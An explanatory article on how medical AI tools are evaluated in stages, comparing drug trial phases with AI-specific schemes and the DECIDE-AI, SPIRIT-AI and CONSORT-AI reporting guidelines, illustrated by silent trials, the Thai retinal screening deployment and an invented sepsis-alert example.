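# Staged Clinical Evaluation of Medical AI: DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and the Trial Record

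## What are clinical trial phases, and why did medical AI need its own version?

Staged clinical evaluation means testing a medical product on a few people while researchers know little about it, then on more people if the early results justify it. Drug developers do this in numbered trial phases. Since about 2020, clinical researchers have been adapting the scheme to artificial intelligence (AI) tools that advise doctors, nurses or patients, such as software that looks for tumours on a scan or suggests a diagnosis. They test a tool on stored records, then in a small live study, then in a randomized trial, and keep monitoring it once clinics use it. Expert groups have written guidelines on what researchers should report about the stages that involve patients: DECIDE-AI for the first live studies, SPIRIT-AI for the plans of randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI for their results.

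### The four phases of drug testing

Developers test a drug in the laboratory and in animals before testing it in people. To begin human trials in the United States, they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. Its reviewers have 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the usual size and length of each trial phase.

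| Phase | What researchers try to learn | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the body handles the drug, what dose it tolerates, which side effects appear quickly | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Whether the drug shows signs of working against the disease, and its short-term side effects | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
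| 3 | Whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |
| 4 | What else emerges after approval, in ordinary use | Several thousand patients | Varies | Does not apply |

Multiplying the shares gives roughly 6 or 7 drugs in 100 that get from a first human dose through phase 3. The federal regulation that defines the first three phases, the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, describes them as generally sequential but allows them to overlap. Developers sometimes merge phases 1 and 2 when a drug is too toxic to give to healthy people.

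The FDA has also changed how much phase 3 evidence it expects. For decades its usual standard was two large controlled trials. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials objected to how the agency made the change, but that one of them, former commissioner Robert Califf, also pointed out that more than half of approvals already rested on a single trial with supporting evidence.

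### Why the order matters

Phase 2 studies are small and short, and they often measure something in the blood or on a scan instead of outcomes patients care about. Promising phase 2 results can therefore be wrong. The FDA's *Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising results in phase 2 but not in phase 3. In 14 cases the larger trials did not confirm that the product worked, in one they did not confirm that it was safe, and in seven they confirmed neither.

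Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, is the starkest example. In phase 2, it raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. Investigators then gave either torcetrapib or a placebo to more than 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. The drug improved cholesterol again, but people taking it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die than those on placebo. The trial ended three years early. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, reduced the suspect protein in patients' blood, but in phase 3 their thinking and daily functioning declined faster than those of patients on placebo.

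The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often phase 2 results mislead, but they do show the value of testing in phases. The sequence did not protect the people in the torcetrapib trial, but it confined the harm to people whom investigators were monitoring. It also gave investigators a comparison group, without which they might have attributed the extra deaths to the patients' existing heart disease.

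### Devices go round in a loop

Makers of medical devices work differently because they can change a device after each test, while a drug molecule stays the same. The FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) distinguishes an exploratory stage, a pivotal stage that supplies the main evidence on safety and effectiveness, and a post-market stage. Developers may go back and forth between these stages as they learn. A typical exploratory project is the early feasibility study, which Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program* describes as a limited clinical investigation that usually takes place before the design is final. Developers are supposed to stop redesigning the device before the pivotal study, because if it kept changing, the results would be hard to attribute to any one version.

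A device's performance also depends on who uses it. The FDA tells developers to consider how much skill a device requires, how long users take to learn it, and what errors its controls are likely to cause. If buyers will get no training, the people running the study should get none either, or the results will make the product look better than it is.

Despite this flexibility, some devices still need a large controlled trial. One of the FDA's 22 cases was the CoStar, a drug-coated stent for narrowed heart arteries. In a trial with 1,700 patients, 11% of those who received it had a major cardiac event within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those who received an established stent. For most diagnostic devices, researchers instead compare the device's results with a trusted reference and don't use those results to treat the patient. In its guidance, the FDA counts algorithms that turn a patient's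 data into a score or classification as diagnostic devices, so such an algorithm can complete its pivotal study before anyone knows whether patients do better with it.

### Advice works only through the person who takes it

Most medical AI discussed here is decision support software, which gives a clinician or patient information or a recommendation about a specific case and leaves the decision to a person. A swallowed tablet acts on the body whatever the prescriber thinks of it, but a recommendation has no effect until somebody notices it, understands it and acts differently. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) propose testing AI in phases and conclude that researchers cannot assess such a tool apart from its intended users. Users will ignore good advice if they distrust the tool and follow bad advice if they trust it too much.

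An algorithm's accuracy in detecting disease is a poor guide to how many patients it will help. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm correctly flags 90 of 100 patients who have a disease, but their doctors would have caught 80 of those 90 anyway. Only the other ten could benefit from the alerts. If the doctors act on half of those ten alerts, and earlier treatment helps one patient in five, then one person in the original hundred is better off. False alarms among healthy patients would offset some of even that benefit.

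This is why Park and colleagues want large trials to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. Clinics seldom need to know whether the algorithm alone outperforms doctors.

### The vocabulary of trials

A randomized controlled trial assigns patients, clinicians or sites by chance to use a new method or not, so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to the method. The torcetrapib trial, for example, assigned patients by chance to the drug or the placebo.

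Randomizing individual patients is a problem in trials of decision support, because a doctor who picks up a habit from the software will carry it over to patients in the comparison group. Cluster randomization avoids this by assigning whole groups. For example, a hospital might randomly assign each doctor to use the tool with every patient or with none. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes randomization by clinician or by institution as the method for trials of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such designs are still unusual across health AI. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomized trials published between 2017 and 2025, lists four cluster trials.

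Clustering increases the number of patients a trial needs, because patients of one doctor tend to resemble each other and each extra one adds less information than a patient of a different doctor would. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With 50 patients per doctor and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

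Sometimes the aim is to show that a cheaper, faster or gentler method is good enough. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the investigators fix in advance. To pass, the whole range of statistical uncertainty around the difference has to stay within that margin. Bristol-Myers Squibb's liver cancer drug brivanib failed such a test against sorafenib, the approved treatment, in more than 1,100 patients. Median survival was close, at 9.5 months with brivanib and 9.9 with sorafenib, but the range of uncertainty extended beyond the margin.

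Trials also differ in whether they measure what clinicians do (a process outcome), such as prescribing the antibiotic that treatment guidelines recommend, or what happens to patients (a patient outcome), such as whether the infection clears. According to the primer, investigators testing language models can trace a process outcome to the software fairly easily, while deaths matter far more but have many other causes. Park and colleagues see gains in intermediate measures as a reason to run a larger trial. That seems right, because better prescribing should help patients, but better cholesterol was also expected to help them and did not.

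### The position in 2019

By 2019 researchers had published many tests of medical AI on stored data but very few trials. The best-known comparison with human experts, *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (2019), reviewed medical imaging studies published since 2012. It covered deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large numbers of examples. In the 14 studies that allowed a direct comparison, algorithms detected 87% of disease cases and health professionals detected 86.4%. The algorithms correctly identified 92.5% of healthy cases as healthy, compared with 90.5% for the professionals.

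That result is a draw, and it came from stored images, with no patient's care at stake. Nearly the whole field relied on stored data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, classed 98% of them as retrospective, meaning that the researchers used existing records.

On 13 May 2019, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, who wrote CONSORT-AI, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry in which researchers announce trials before running them, for the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that they found 316 registered trials, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results.

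Seven out of 62 may understate how many trials report their results, because some of the completed trials could have finished only weeks before the count. In a later study, *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) allowed every study three years to report. They looked at studies completed before 2021, of which there were, by coincidence, also 316, and found results for 20.6%. Among the randomized trials, 27 out of 74 (36.5%) had results. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since the search used registry numbers to link studies to their publications and would miss articles that left the number out. Even so, the results of most of these studies had not reached the places where doctors and reviewers look.

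Registrations have since risen sharply. In *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) retrieved 5,828 records from the same registry up to April 2026, and an AI classifier identified all but 958 as actually using AI. The two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because this search used 16 terms where the 2019 group had used three, and nearly half of the records it found were observational studies. The earlier pattern also holds for large language models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which surveyed 11,628 reports, describes randomized evaluations as scarce, and the models in them were a median of 21 months old.

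### How experts write a reporting guideline

Poor reporting made the few existing trials harder to use. Of the seven with results in 2019, two referred to CONSORT, the general checklist for reports of randomized trials, and one supplied its protocol, the plan written beforehand. CONSORT dates from 1996, and its 2010 version had 25 items, including how investigators generated the random sequence and how many patients dropped out. It had nothing specific on details such as which version of an algorithm the doctors were using.

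A checklist of this kind is a reporting guideline, which lists what a published study must disclose. It does not cover how to run the study, so a bad trial can meet every item if its report fully describes its faults.

Experts usually develop a reporting guideline through a Delphi survey, voting on a list of items in repeated rounds, and then meet to settle the text. For CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, Liu and colleagues first drew up 29 candidate items from published trials, an earlier review and conversations with specialists. They invited 169 people to vote, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators and patients. Voters scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical". The first round brought 103 responses and the second 91, along with 12 suggestions for new items.

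In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days, reviewed all 41 items and their scores, and voted anonymously. An item needed 80% of the vote to be included. The steering group had chosen that threshold because it seemed reasonable to them, and had found many of the voters through its own contacts, so the outcome is best understood as the considered agreement of interested people. Nobody had tested whether each item would improve a trial report. Wording could also decide whether an item passed. One on how investigators handled missing or poor-quality input data received 77%, then 97% after the group rewrote it and voted again. After a further 34 people had checked the draft for clarity, Liu and colleagues published 14 new items in September 2020, for authors to report alongside the original 25.

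## How have researchers mapped drug trial phases onto medical AI?

Medical AI has no official trial phases, so researchers have proposed their own. In 2020, Park and colleagues at IBM proposed phases numbered 0 to 4, after the drug phases. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, included a figure that lines up the testing of AI with that of drugs and new operations. A 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* by You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed a four-phase plan for hospitals.

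To compare the three schemes, suppose a hospital's software team builds an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Every hour, the software reads each patient's temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record. It calculates the patient's chance of developing sepsis and messages the nurse if that chance is high enough.

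### Choosing the dose of an alert

In phase 0 of Park and colleagues' scheme, the team checks that its old patient records are accurate, complete and representative, then builds the algorithm and measures its accuracy on those records. It also measures how well staff already spot sepsis, as a baseline for the software, and observes nurses at work to learn whether they need an alert and when they could act on one.

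Phase 1 of a drug trial looks for a dose that people can tolerate. For a sepsis alert, the comparable decision is how high a patient's risk must be before the software sends an alert. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. With a low threshold, the software might catch 45 of them and raise false alarms about 190 other patients, so about one alert in five would be correct. With a high threshold, it might catch only 30 but raise 38 false alarms, so nearly half the alerts would be correct.

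Accuracy figures can't settle where to set the alert threshold, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If a correct alert has benefit *B* and a false alarm has harm *C*, an alert is worth sending when the patient's risk *p* satisfies *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). A team that thinks one correct alert is worth nine false alarms would set the threshold at 10%. Park and colleagues give no formula, but they point out that whoever sets the threshold often needs to know what the errors mean clinically.

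They also treat information as something to dose. The message could be only a warning, or it could include the calculated risk and the test results behind it. It could arrive immediately or when the nurse next opens the patient's record. The right amount of information may depend on who is reading it, much as a drug's dose may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function.

The side effects mostly affect the staff. Nurses may trust the alert too much and stop looking closely at patients it hasn't flagged. The messages may interrupt other work, overload people with information or contradict what an experienced clinician can see. Park and colleagues suggest looking for these problems in phase 1 by giving staff made-up cases. In phase 2, the intended users try the tool under controlled conditions in a medical setting. The team might compare two versions of the message or run a pilot on a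 ward. Because most of this testing is done in laboratory conditions, it usually measures process outcomes.

Phase 3 is a trial against usual care and phase 4 is monitoring, much as for drugs. But the sequence is designed for a product that stays the same long enough to move through it. Park and colleagues warn that this is a particular weakness of their scheme for software that keeps learning, because a change in the data or in the model's performance may force a team to repeat several phases at once. If the hospital retrained its sepsis alert every month, it might have to recheck the accuracy, the threshold and the nurses' reactions each time.

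### What AI has in common with surgery

The DECIDE-AI figure has five columns: preclinical development, offline validation, small studies of safety and usefulness, large studies of safety and effectiveness, and surveillance after adoption. The column for small studies includes drug phases 1 and 2 alongside early live evaluation, in which the software's output can affect real care. In this scheme, the sepsis alert reaches the equivalent of a phase 1 drug trial only when nurses on a real ward start to receive its messages. Everything in Park and colleagues' phase 1 comes before that point.

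The figure's other comparison is with IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), a framework for testing new operations and surgical devices. Its creators published it in 2009 and updated it in 2019, according to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. Surgeons had often adopted new techniques before anyone knew the risks. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* cites disastrous consequences for patients from silicone breast implants, vaginal mesh and metal-on-metal hip replacements.

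Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) set out the stages of the IDEAL framework in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*. Stage 0 is preclinical work. Stage 1 is the first use in humans, which *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* describes as involving fewer than ten carefully selected patients. In stage 2a, surgeons are still changing the technique and should record each change. In stage 2b, several centres settle on a version of the technique and determine which patients should have it. In stage 3, researchers compare that version with standard treatment, usually in a randomized trial, and in stage 4 they follow patients through long-term registries.

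The DECIDE-AI group noted that AI tools, like operations and medical devices, can change during early testing and depend on their users. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* makes a similar point about surgery, where the outcome depends on the skill of the surgeon and the whole team, and on how far along the learning curve they are. In the sepsis example, the nurses would also have to learn when to rely on the alert, and the team would probably reword a message that kept confusing them. Drug trials have no good equivalent of this learning or rewording, so surgery is the closer model for the small live studies in the middle of the sequence.

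Surgery is a less useful comparison for offline validation, which the DECIDE-AI group marked as applying only to AI. A hospital can run software on its current patients without affecting their care, as long as their doctors don't see its predictions, but an operation always affects the patient.

### Silent evaluation

In a silent or shadow evaluation of a sepsis model, the team keeps the software at one version, connects it to the hospital's live data, and stores its predictions where the treating staff can't see them. Staff carry on as usual. The researchers later check the predictions against which patients developed sepsis.

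Hiding the output also keeps the comparison fair. If nurses saw the alerts and patients got antibiotics sooner, some would never develop sepsis, and correct alerts would look like false alarms.

van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, show which parts of a system such a test covers. Their own framework, SALIENT, divides a clinical AI system into the model, the data pipeline that feeds it, the screen or message that staff see, and the clinical workflow around it. A study on old records needs only the model and a fixed set of data. A silent study adds the live data pipeline, and a pilot adds the other two parts. A silent study is therefore the first chance to see whether the laboratory results arrive before the software needs them, or arrive at all.

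In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) give an example of what can go wrong at this point. They had built a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children to predict from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery or get better by itself. They had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and set aside a fifth for testing. On the test set, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning there was a 90% chance that it would give a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

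From August to December 2020 they ran the model silently on new patients, and its score fell to 0.50. At the threshold they had chosen, it labelled all 523 new kidney scans as obstructed.

The main problem was the format of the image files. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to 0.85. They had suspected a change in the patients, since the children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51.

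They then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on new data. The image-only version scored 0.92. It caught 99% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 52% of the others. Testing on more of the original images would not have exposed the fault, because they shared the format the model had learned from. If the first live test had been a clinical trial, doctors would have received a warning about every child. Because that test was silent, the team found and corrected the error before any child's treatment depended on the model.

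Silent running can also expose mistakes in how developers chose their training patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside electronic medical records, warns about selecting patients by facts that nobody knows at the time of the prediction. For example, the sepsis team might have trained its alert only on patients who stayed at least two days, to get plenty of data on each. On the ward, nobody knows in advance who will stay that long, so the software also has to score short-stay patients, who were missing from its training data.

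The team can also count the alerts. With the low threshold above, a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month would generate about eight a day. They can then compare the time of each alert with the time doctors gave antibiotics to estimate how much earlier treatment might have begun. If an alert came four hours before the antibiotics, treatment could have started at most four hours earlier, and only if somebody had acted on the alert immediately.

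A silent evaluation cannot show whether staff would act on the software's output, misread it or rely on it too much, because they never see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS hospital trust in England that tested chest X-ray software without showing its output to radiologists or clinicians. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, but it also meant that the trust could not find out how strong that tendency would be. Kwong and colleagues asked families for their views, and 68% of 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care, but questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what people will do in the clinic.

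Silent evaluation is becoming more common. *STEP* (2026), which presents a system for testing pathology software this way, cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), researchers there reviewed silent trials worldwide and found huge variation in how teams ran them and what they measured. Some teams used measures with no clinical value, and others reported almost nothing about how the model performed in a clinical setting. As of February 2026, there were no formal guidelines for silent trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is drafting guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the kidney study, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

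### A plan for hospitals

You and colleagues wrote for hospitals that are deciding whether to use a tool, including tools that regulators may not class as medical devices. They named the four phases safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026), a column by two industry consultants, describes what happens in each phase.

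In phase 1, the hospital tests the sepsis alert on old records or runs it silently, so it doesn't affect care. The team compares the patients in the training data with the hospital's own and checks whether the alert works equally well for different groups. In phase 2, the team connects the alert to live clinical data, but few staff, if any, see the predictions until the team has thoroughly vetted them. The team decides whether a nurse, a doctor or a pharmacist will respond to each alert. It also starts to estimate what the tool will cost and save, so that hospitals don't keep piloting tools they could never afford to adopt.

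In phase 3, the hospital introduces the alert in more departments and compares the results with usual care. Anbil and Khot's example is software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. Stanford and Mass General Brigham tried it in several specialties. Evaluators compared its notes with those clinicians had written themselves and assessed burnout among the clinicians. Phase 4 is continued monitoring. Hospitals can learn a good deal from the comments staff type when they override an alert, and they can switch off a tool that isn't helping.

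The word "efficacy" is a poor fit for phase 2. In drug research it means that a treatment works under trial conditions, but in phase 2 staff can't see the alerts, so the alerts have no effect on anyone. The hospital mostly learns whether the predictions are accurate on live data. Anbil and Khot's account also leaves it unclear where a small live study belongs. A study in which the first few nurses act on the alerts could come at the end of phase 2 or the beginning of phase 3, although the DECIDE-AI group devoted a whole guideline to this step.

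### What "passed phase 2" can mean

The table follows the sepsis alert through the three schemes. Some placements are approximate. For example, Park and colleagues don't list silent evaluation separately, but they put the first tests on real-world data in phase 1.

| Test of the sepsis alert | Park and colleagues | DECIDE-AI figure | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on old records | Phases 0 and 1 | Preclinical development | Phase 1 |
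| Run it on current patients with the output hidden | Phase 1 | Offline validation, with no drug equivalent | Phase 1 or 2 |
| Let nurses on one ward use it | Phase 2 | Early live evaluation, alongside drug phases 1 and 2 | Late phase 2 or early phase 3 |
| Compare it with usual care on a large scale | Phase 3 | Comparative evaluation, alongside drug phase 3 | Phase 3 |
| Monitor it after adoption | Phase 4 | Surveillance, alongside drug phase 4 | Phase 4 |

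The schemes are similar at the end of the process but differ at the beginning and middle, where most medical AI is. Suppose a company tells a hospital that its sepsis alert has "passed phase 2". Under Park and colleagues' scheme, nurses have tried the alert, though perhaps only on made-up cases. Under You and colleagues' plan, it may have run on thousands of patients without any nurse seeing it. A buyer who follows the DECIDE-AI figure would assume that staff had used it to care for real patients, and one who knows only drug trials might assume that it had helped some of them.

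Other schemes define the phases in still other ways. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) defines phase 2 as silent deployment and cautions that success there does not by itself justify showing clinicians the recommendations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), a framework from Google, defines phase 1 as developing a general model and phase 2 as developing a product from it. Phase 2 can end with anything from a silent trial to a staged release. In SALIENT, stage II is a study of old records.

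Researchers have also mapped IDEAL's surgical stages onto AI in different ways. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts IDEAL for AI by putting work on old records and silent testing in stage 2a and starting live use in stage 2b, whereas the DECIDE-AI figure places stage 2a alongside live use. Saini and colleagues' choice is sensible because developers may train an algorithm on millions of records before anyone has used it in care. The framework needs a place for that evidence, even though it doesn't show how the algorithm performs in live use.

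A drug study with 3,000 participants is probably in phase 3, whereas an AI study with 3 million records may be at the very beginning. Saini and colleagues therefore ask teams to write down in advance what a system must achieve to move to the next stage, rather than tying stages to numbers of patients. Without such criteria, a system may be said to have passed a stage only because the study ended. For software that outlines brain tumours to help plan surgery, the live pilot would measure how long surgeons take to approve an outline, how often they correct it and whether it changes their plans.

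Even a shared set of definitions might not be enough. Richards and colleagues examined 48 surgical studies whose authors said they had followed IDEAL, and found that they used inconsistent, undefined terms to describe how new a procedure was. One study's authors couldn't say whether it was at stage 1 or 2a. Stage 2b is supposed to involve several centres, but five of the six studies labelled 2b took place in one. The searches ended in 2020, more than a decade after IDEAL first appeared.

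Medical AI has had less time than drug research to settle its terms, and the DECIDE-AI group acknowledged in 2022 that the field had no commonly agreed names or definitions for its stages. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a review of studies of eye disease software, still found the meaning of "early live clinical evaluation" ambiguous. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, criticizes writers for citing very different kinds of study as if they all supported the same claims about deployment. A plain description avoids most of this confusion. "We ran the alert silently for three months" or "twelve nurses used it on one ward for six weeks" is more informative than a phase number and shows a hospital what it still needs to test.

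## What does DECIDE-AI ask of the first live studies?

DECIDE-AI (Developmental and Exploratory Clinical Investigations of Decision Support Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence) is the reporting guideline for the first live studies. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published it in two journals at once, as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It applies to a stage of testing, whatever the study's design, so researchers can use it with or without a comparison group, as long as the software can affect a patient's care and a person still makes the decision.

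### An accurate tool in Thai clinics

A Google project in Thailand, which began before the guideline existed, shows what can go wrong at this stage. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but it had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software detected the retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Researchers had already tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

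For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics using the software. Its developers had set it to reject photos below a certain quality to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected photos had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photos. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

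The researchers changed the referral rule during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review rejected photos alongside the patient's medical records to check that a referral was necessary. The tool also let nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the trouble to a poor understanding of how the clinics worked and to an algorithm that could not handle low-quality images. The second criticism is a little harsh, because rejecting those images was a deliberate safeguard. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme, also found the software 94.7% accurate in live use for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image. But accuracy figures don't measure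 the day's pay a patient loses to an unnecessary journey, so researchers had to observe the clinics to find that out.

### Who wrote the checklist

Like the CONSORT-AI group, Vasey and colleagues held two rounds of Delphi voting and then a meeting. They recruited from 20 groups of people with an interest in medical AI, including clinicians, engineers, patient representatives, hospital managers, regulators and funders. The first round had 123 participants and the second had 138. A total of 151 people from 18 countries took part in at least one round.

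Participants began the first round by answering four open questions about what an early live study should report, writing nearly 44,000 words in total. They also scored a draft list of 54 items. The researchers used the scores and comments to reword, merge, split and add items, leaving 53. They dropped only two outright, both about health economics, which many participants considered a separate kind of evaluation.

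In June 2021, a consensus group of 16 met online over three days and voted anonymously on the items, each of which needed 80% of the vote to be included. Another 16 experts then checked whether the wording was clear and usable. The final checklist has 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 parts, and 10 generic ones, such as the study's objectives and the authors' conflicts of interest.

Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that European experts, and British ones in particular, were over-represented. They also had few early live studies to learn from when they drew up the first list, so the checklist is partly a prediction of what would matter in such studies.

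### Reporting on 80 patients and 12 nurses

To see what the AI items add, suppose the hospital from the earlier example tries its sepsis alert on one ward for six weeks, with 80 patients and 12 nurses. The alert uses the low threshold, which produces many false alarms. The results in this table are invented.

| Subject | What the team might report |
|---|---|
| Users | 12 of the ward's 20 nurses volunteered, with a median of six years' experience |
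| Training | One 45-minute session with made-up cases |
| System | Version 1.3, using hourly vital signs and the latest blood results |
| Patients and data | 84 patients were eligible, but four had too little data for the software to score |
| Use | 19 alerts, of which nurses opened 17; four of the 19 patients had sepsis |
| Agreement | Nurses called a doctor after 11 alerts. Of the other eight, two were unopened, five concerned patients whose fast pulse the nurses put down to recent surgery, and one concerned a patient already on antibiotics |
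| Modifications | From week 4, at the nurses' request, the message showed the test results behind the alert. Nurses called a doctor after 4 of 10 alerts before the change and 7 of 9 after it |
| Errors | Blood results stopped arriving for nine hours in week 2, and the software used old ones |
| Harm | None found |
| Usability | An average of 71 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire; three nurses said the alert was easy to miss |
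| Learning curve | Nurses took a median of 22 minutes to check a patient in the first three weeks and nine minutes in the last three |

After long discussion, the DECIDE-AI experts decided that users should count as study participants, because researchers collect data about them and because their experience can change how well the tool works. A drug trial report, by contrast, would describe the 80 patients in detail but probably include little about the nurses who handed out the tablets. In the alert study, the 12 volunteers may have been keener on the alert than the eight nurses who stayed out. A hospital would want to know that before giving the tool to everyone.

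Authors also have to give entry criteria for the data, not only for the patients. In Thailand, a patient could qualify for screening but have a photograph that didn't meet the criteria. In the sepsis study, four patients dropped out because of gaps in their records. The report should include this, because the alert would not help patients like them. Describing how the data reached the software matters for the same reason. The Toronto kidney model failed because the image format changed, which a description of the algorithm alone would not have revealed.

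The nurses followed 11 of the 19 alerts, or 58%. Following all of them would have meant calling a doctor for 15 false alarms, so 58% isn't necessarily a disappointing result. The nurses' reasons for ignoring alerts are more useful than the percentage. Five involved recent surgery, so the developers might try adding the date of the patient's last operation to the model.

The effect of the modification is hard to separate from the learning curve. Nurses responded faster in the second half of the study, but the message also changed at the halfway point. The study can't show whether they had got used to the alert or found the new message clearer. DECIDE-AI requires authors to date each change and report what happened afterwards, so readers can at least see this problem, which an average over the six weeks would have hidden.

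DECIDE-AI lists errors and harm separately because an error can be harmless by luck. If a patient had deteriorated during the nine hours without new blood results, the software might have missed it. Authors should report how often such faults occurred, their apparent causes, whether they could be corrected, and how they might affect care.

### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the early studies that Vasey and colleagues found had a comparison group, usually the same clinicians working without the AI, but the experts made comparison groups optional. Early studies are usually too small to show that a tool works, and they have other purposes. If the hospital split its 80 patients into two equal groups, each would contain about two people with sepsis.

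Even a study with a comparison can be hard to interpret. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms, with 100 patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Independent reviewers, who did not know which was which, rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' lists. But the clinicians had received AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before seeing each patient, so the ratings don't measure how well they would have done without AMIE.

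Opinions also differed on whether developers may change the software during a study. Some researchers would forbid unplanned changes in a large comparative trial, just as device makers are supposed to settle the design before a pivotal study. The DECIDE-AI experts allowed changes in early studies if the team makes them safely and reports them. Early studies are partly meant to find a version worth testing in a trial. A ban would have forced the hospital either to keep a message its nurses found unhelpful or to start the study again.

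Some experts wanted human factors, meaning how people understand and use the system, reported separately because researchers can study them before the tool reaches patients. The group kept them in the checklist, reasoning that earlier tests won't find every problem. Earlier tests did miss problems in Thailand, where the darkness of the screening room and the speed of the internet mattered as much as what the nurse saw on the screen.

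DECIDE-AI leaves out two subjects that many people would expect it to cover, interpretability and trust, because there was no generally accepted way to measure either. Interpretability is how far users can understand why the software gave a particular answer. Its supporters thought it would increase users' trust and help them weigh the advice, while others argued that an answer can be useful even if nobody can explain it. The group agreed that trust affects how much influence a tool has, and that it changes as people gain experience. Trust can also affect when a trial should begin collecting data. If the sepsis trial began in the nurses' first week, it would partly measure how they behave with an unfamiliar alert. Vasey and colleagues admit that writing guidelines by consensus tends to produce conservative results.

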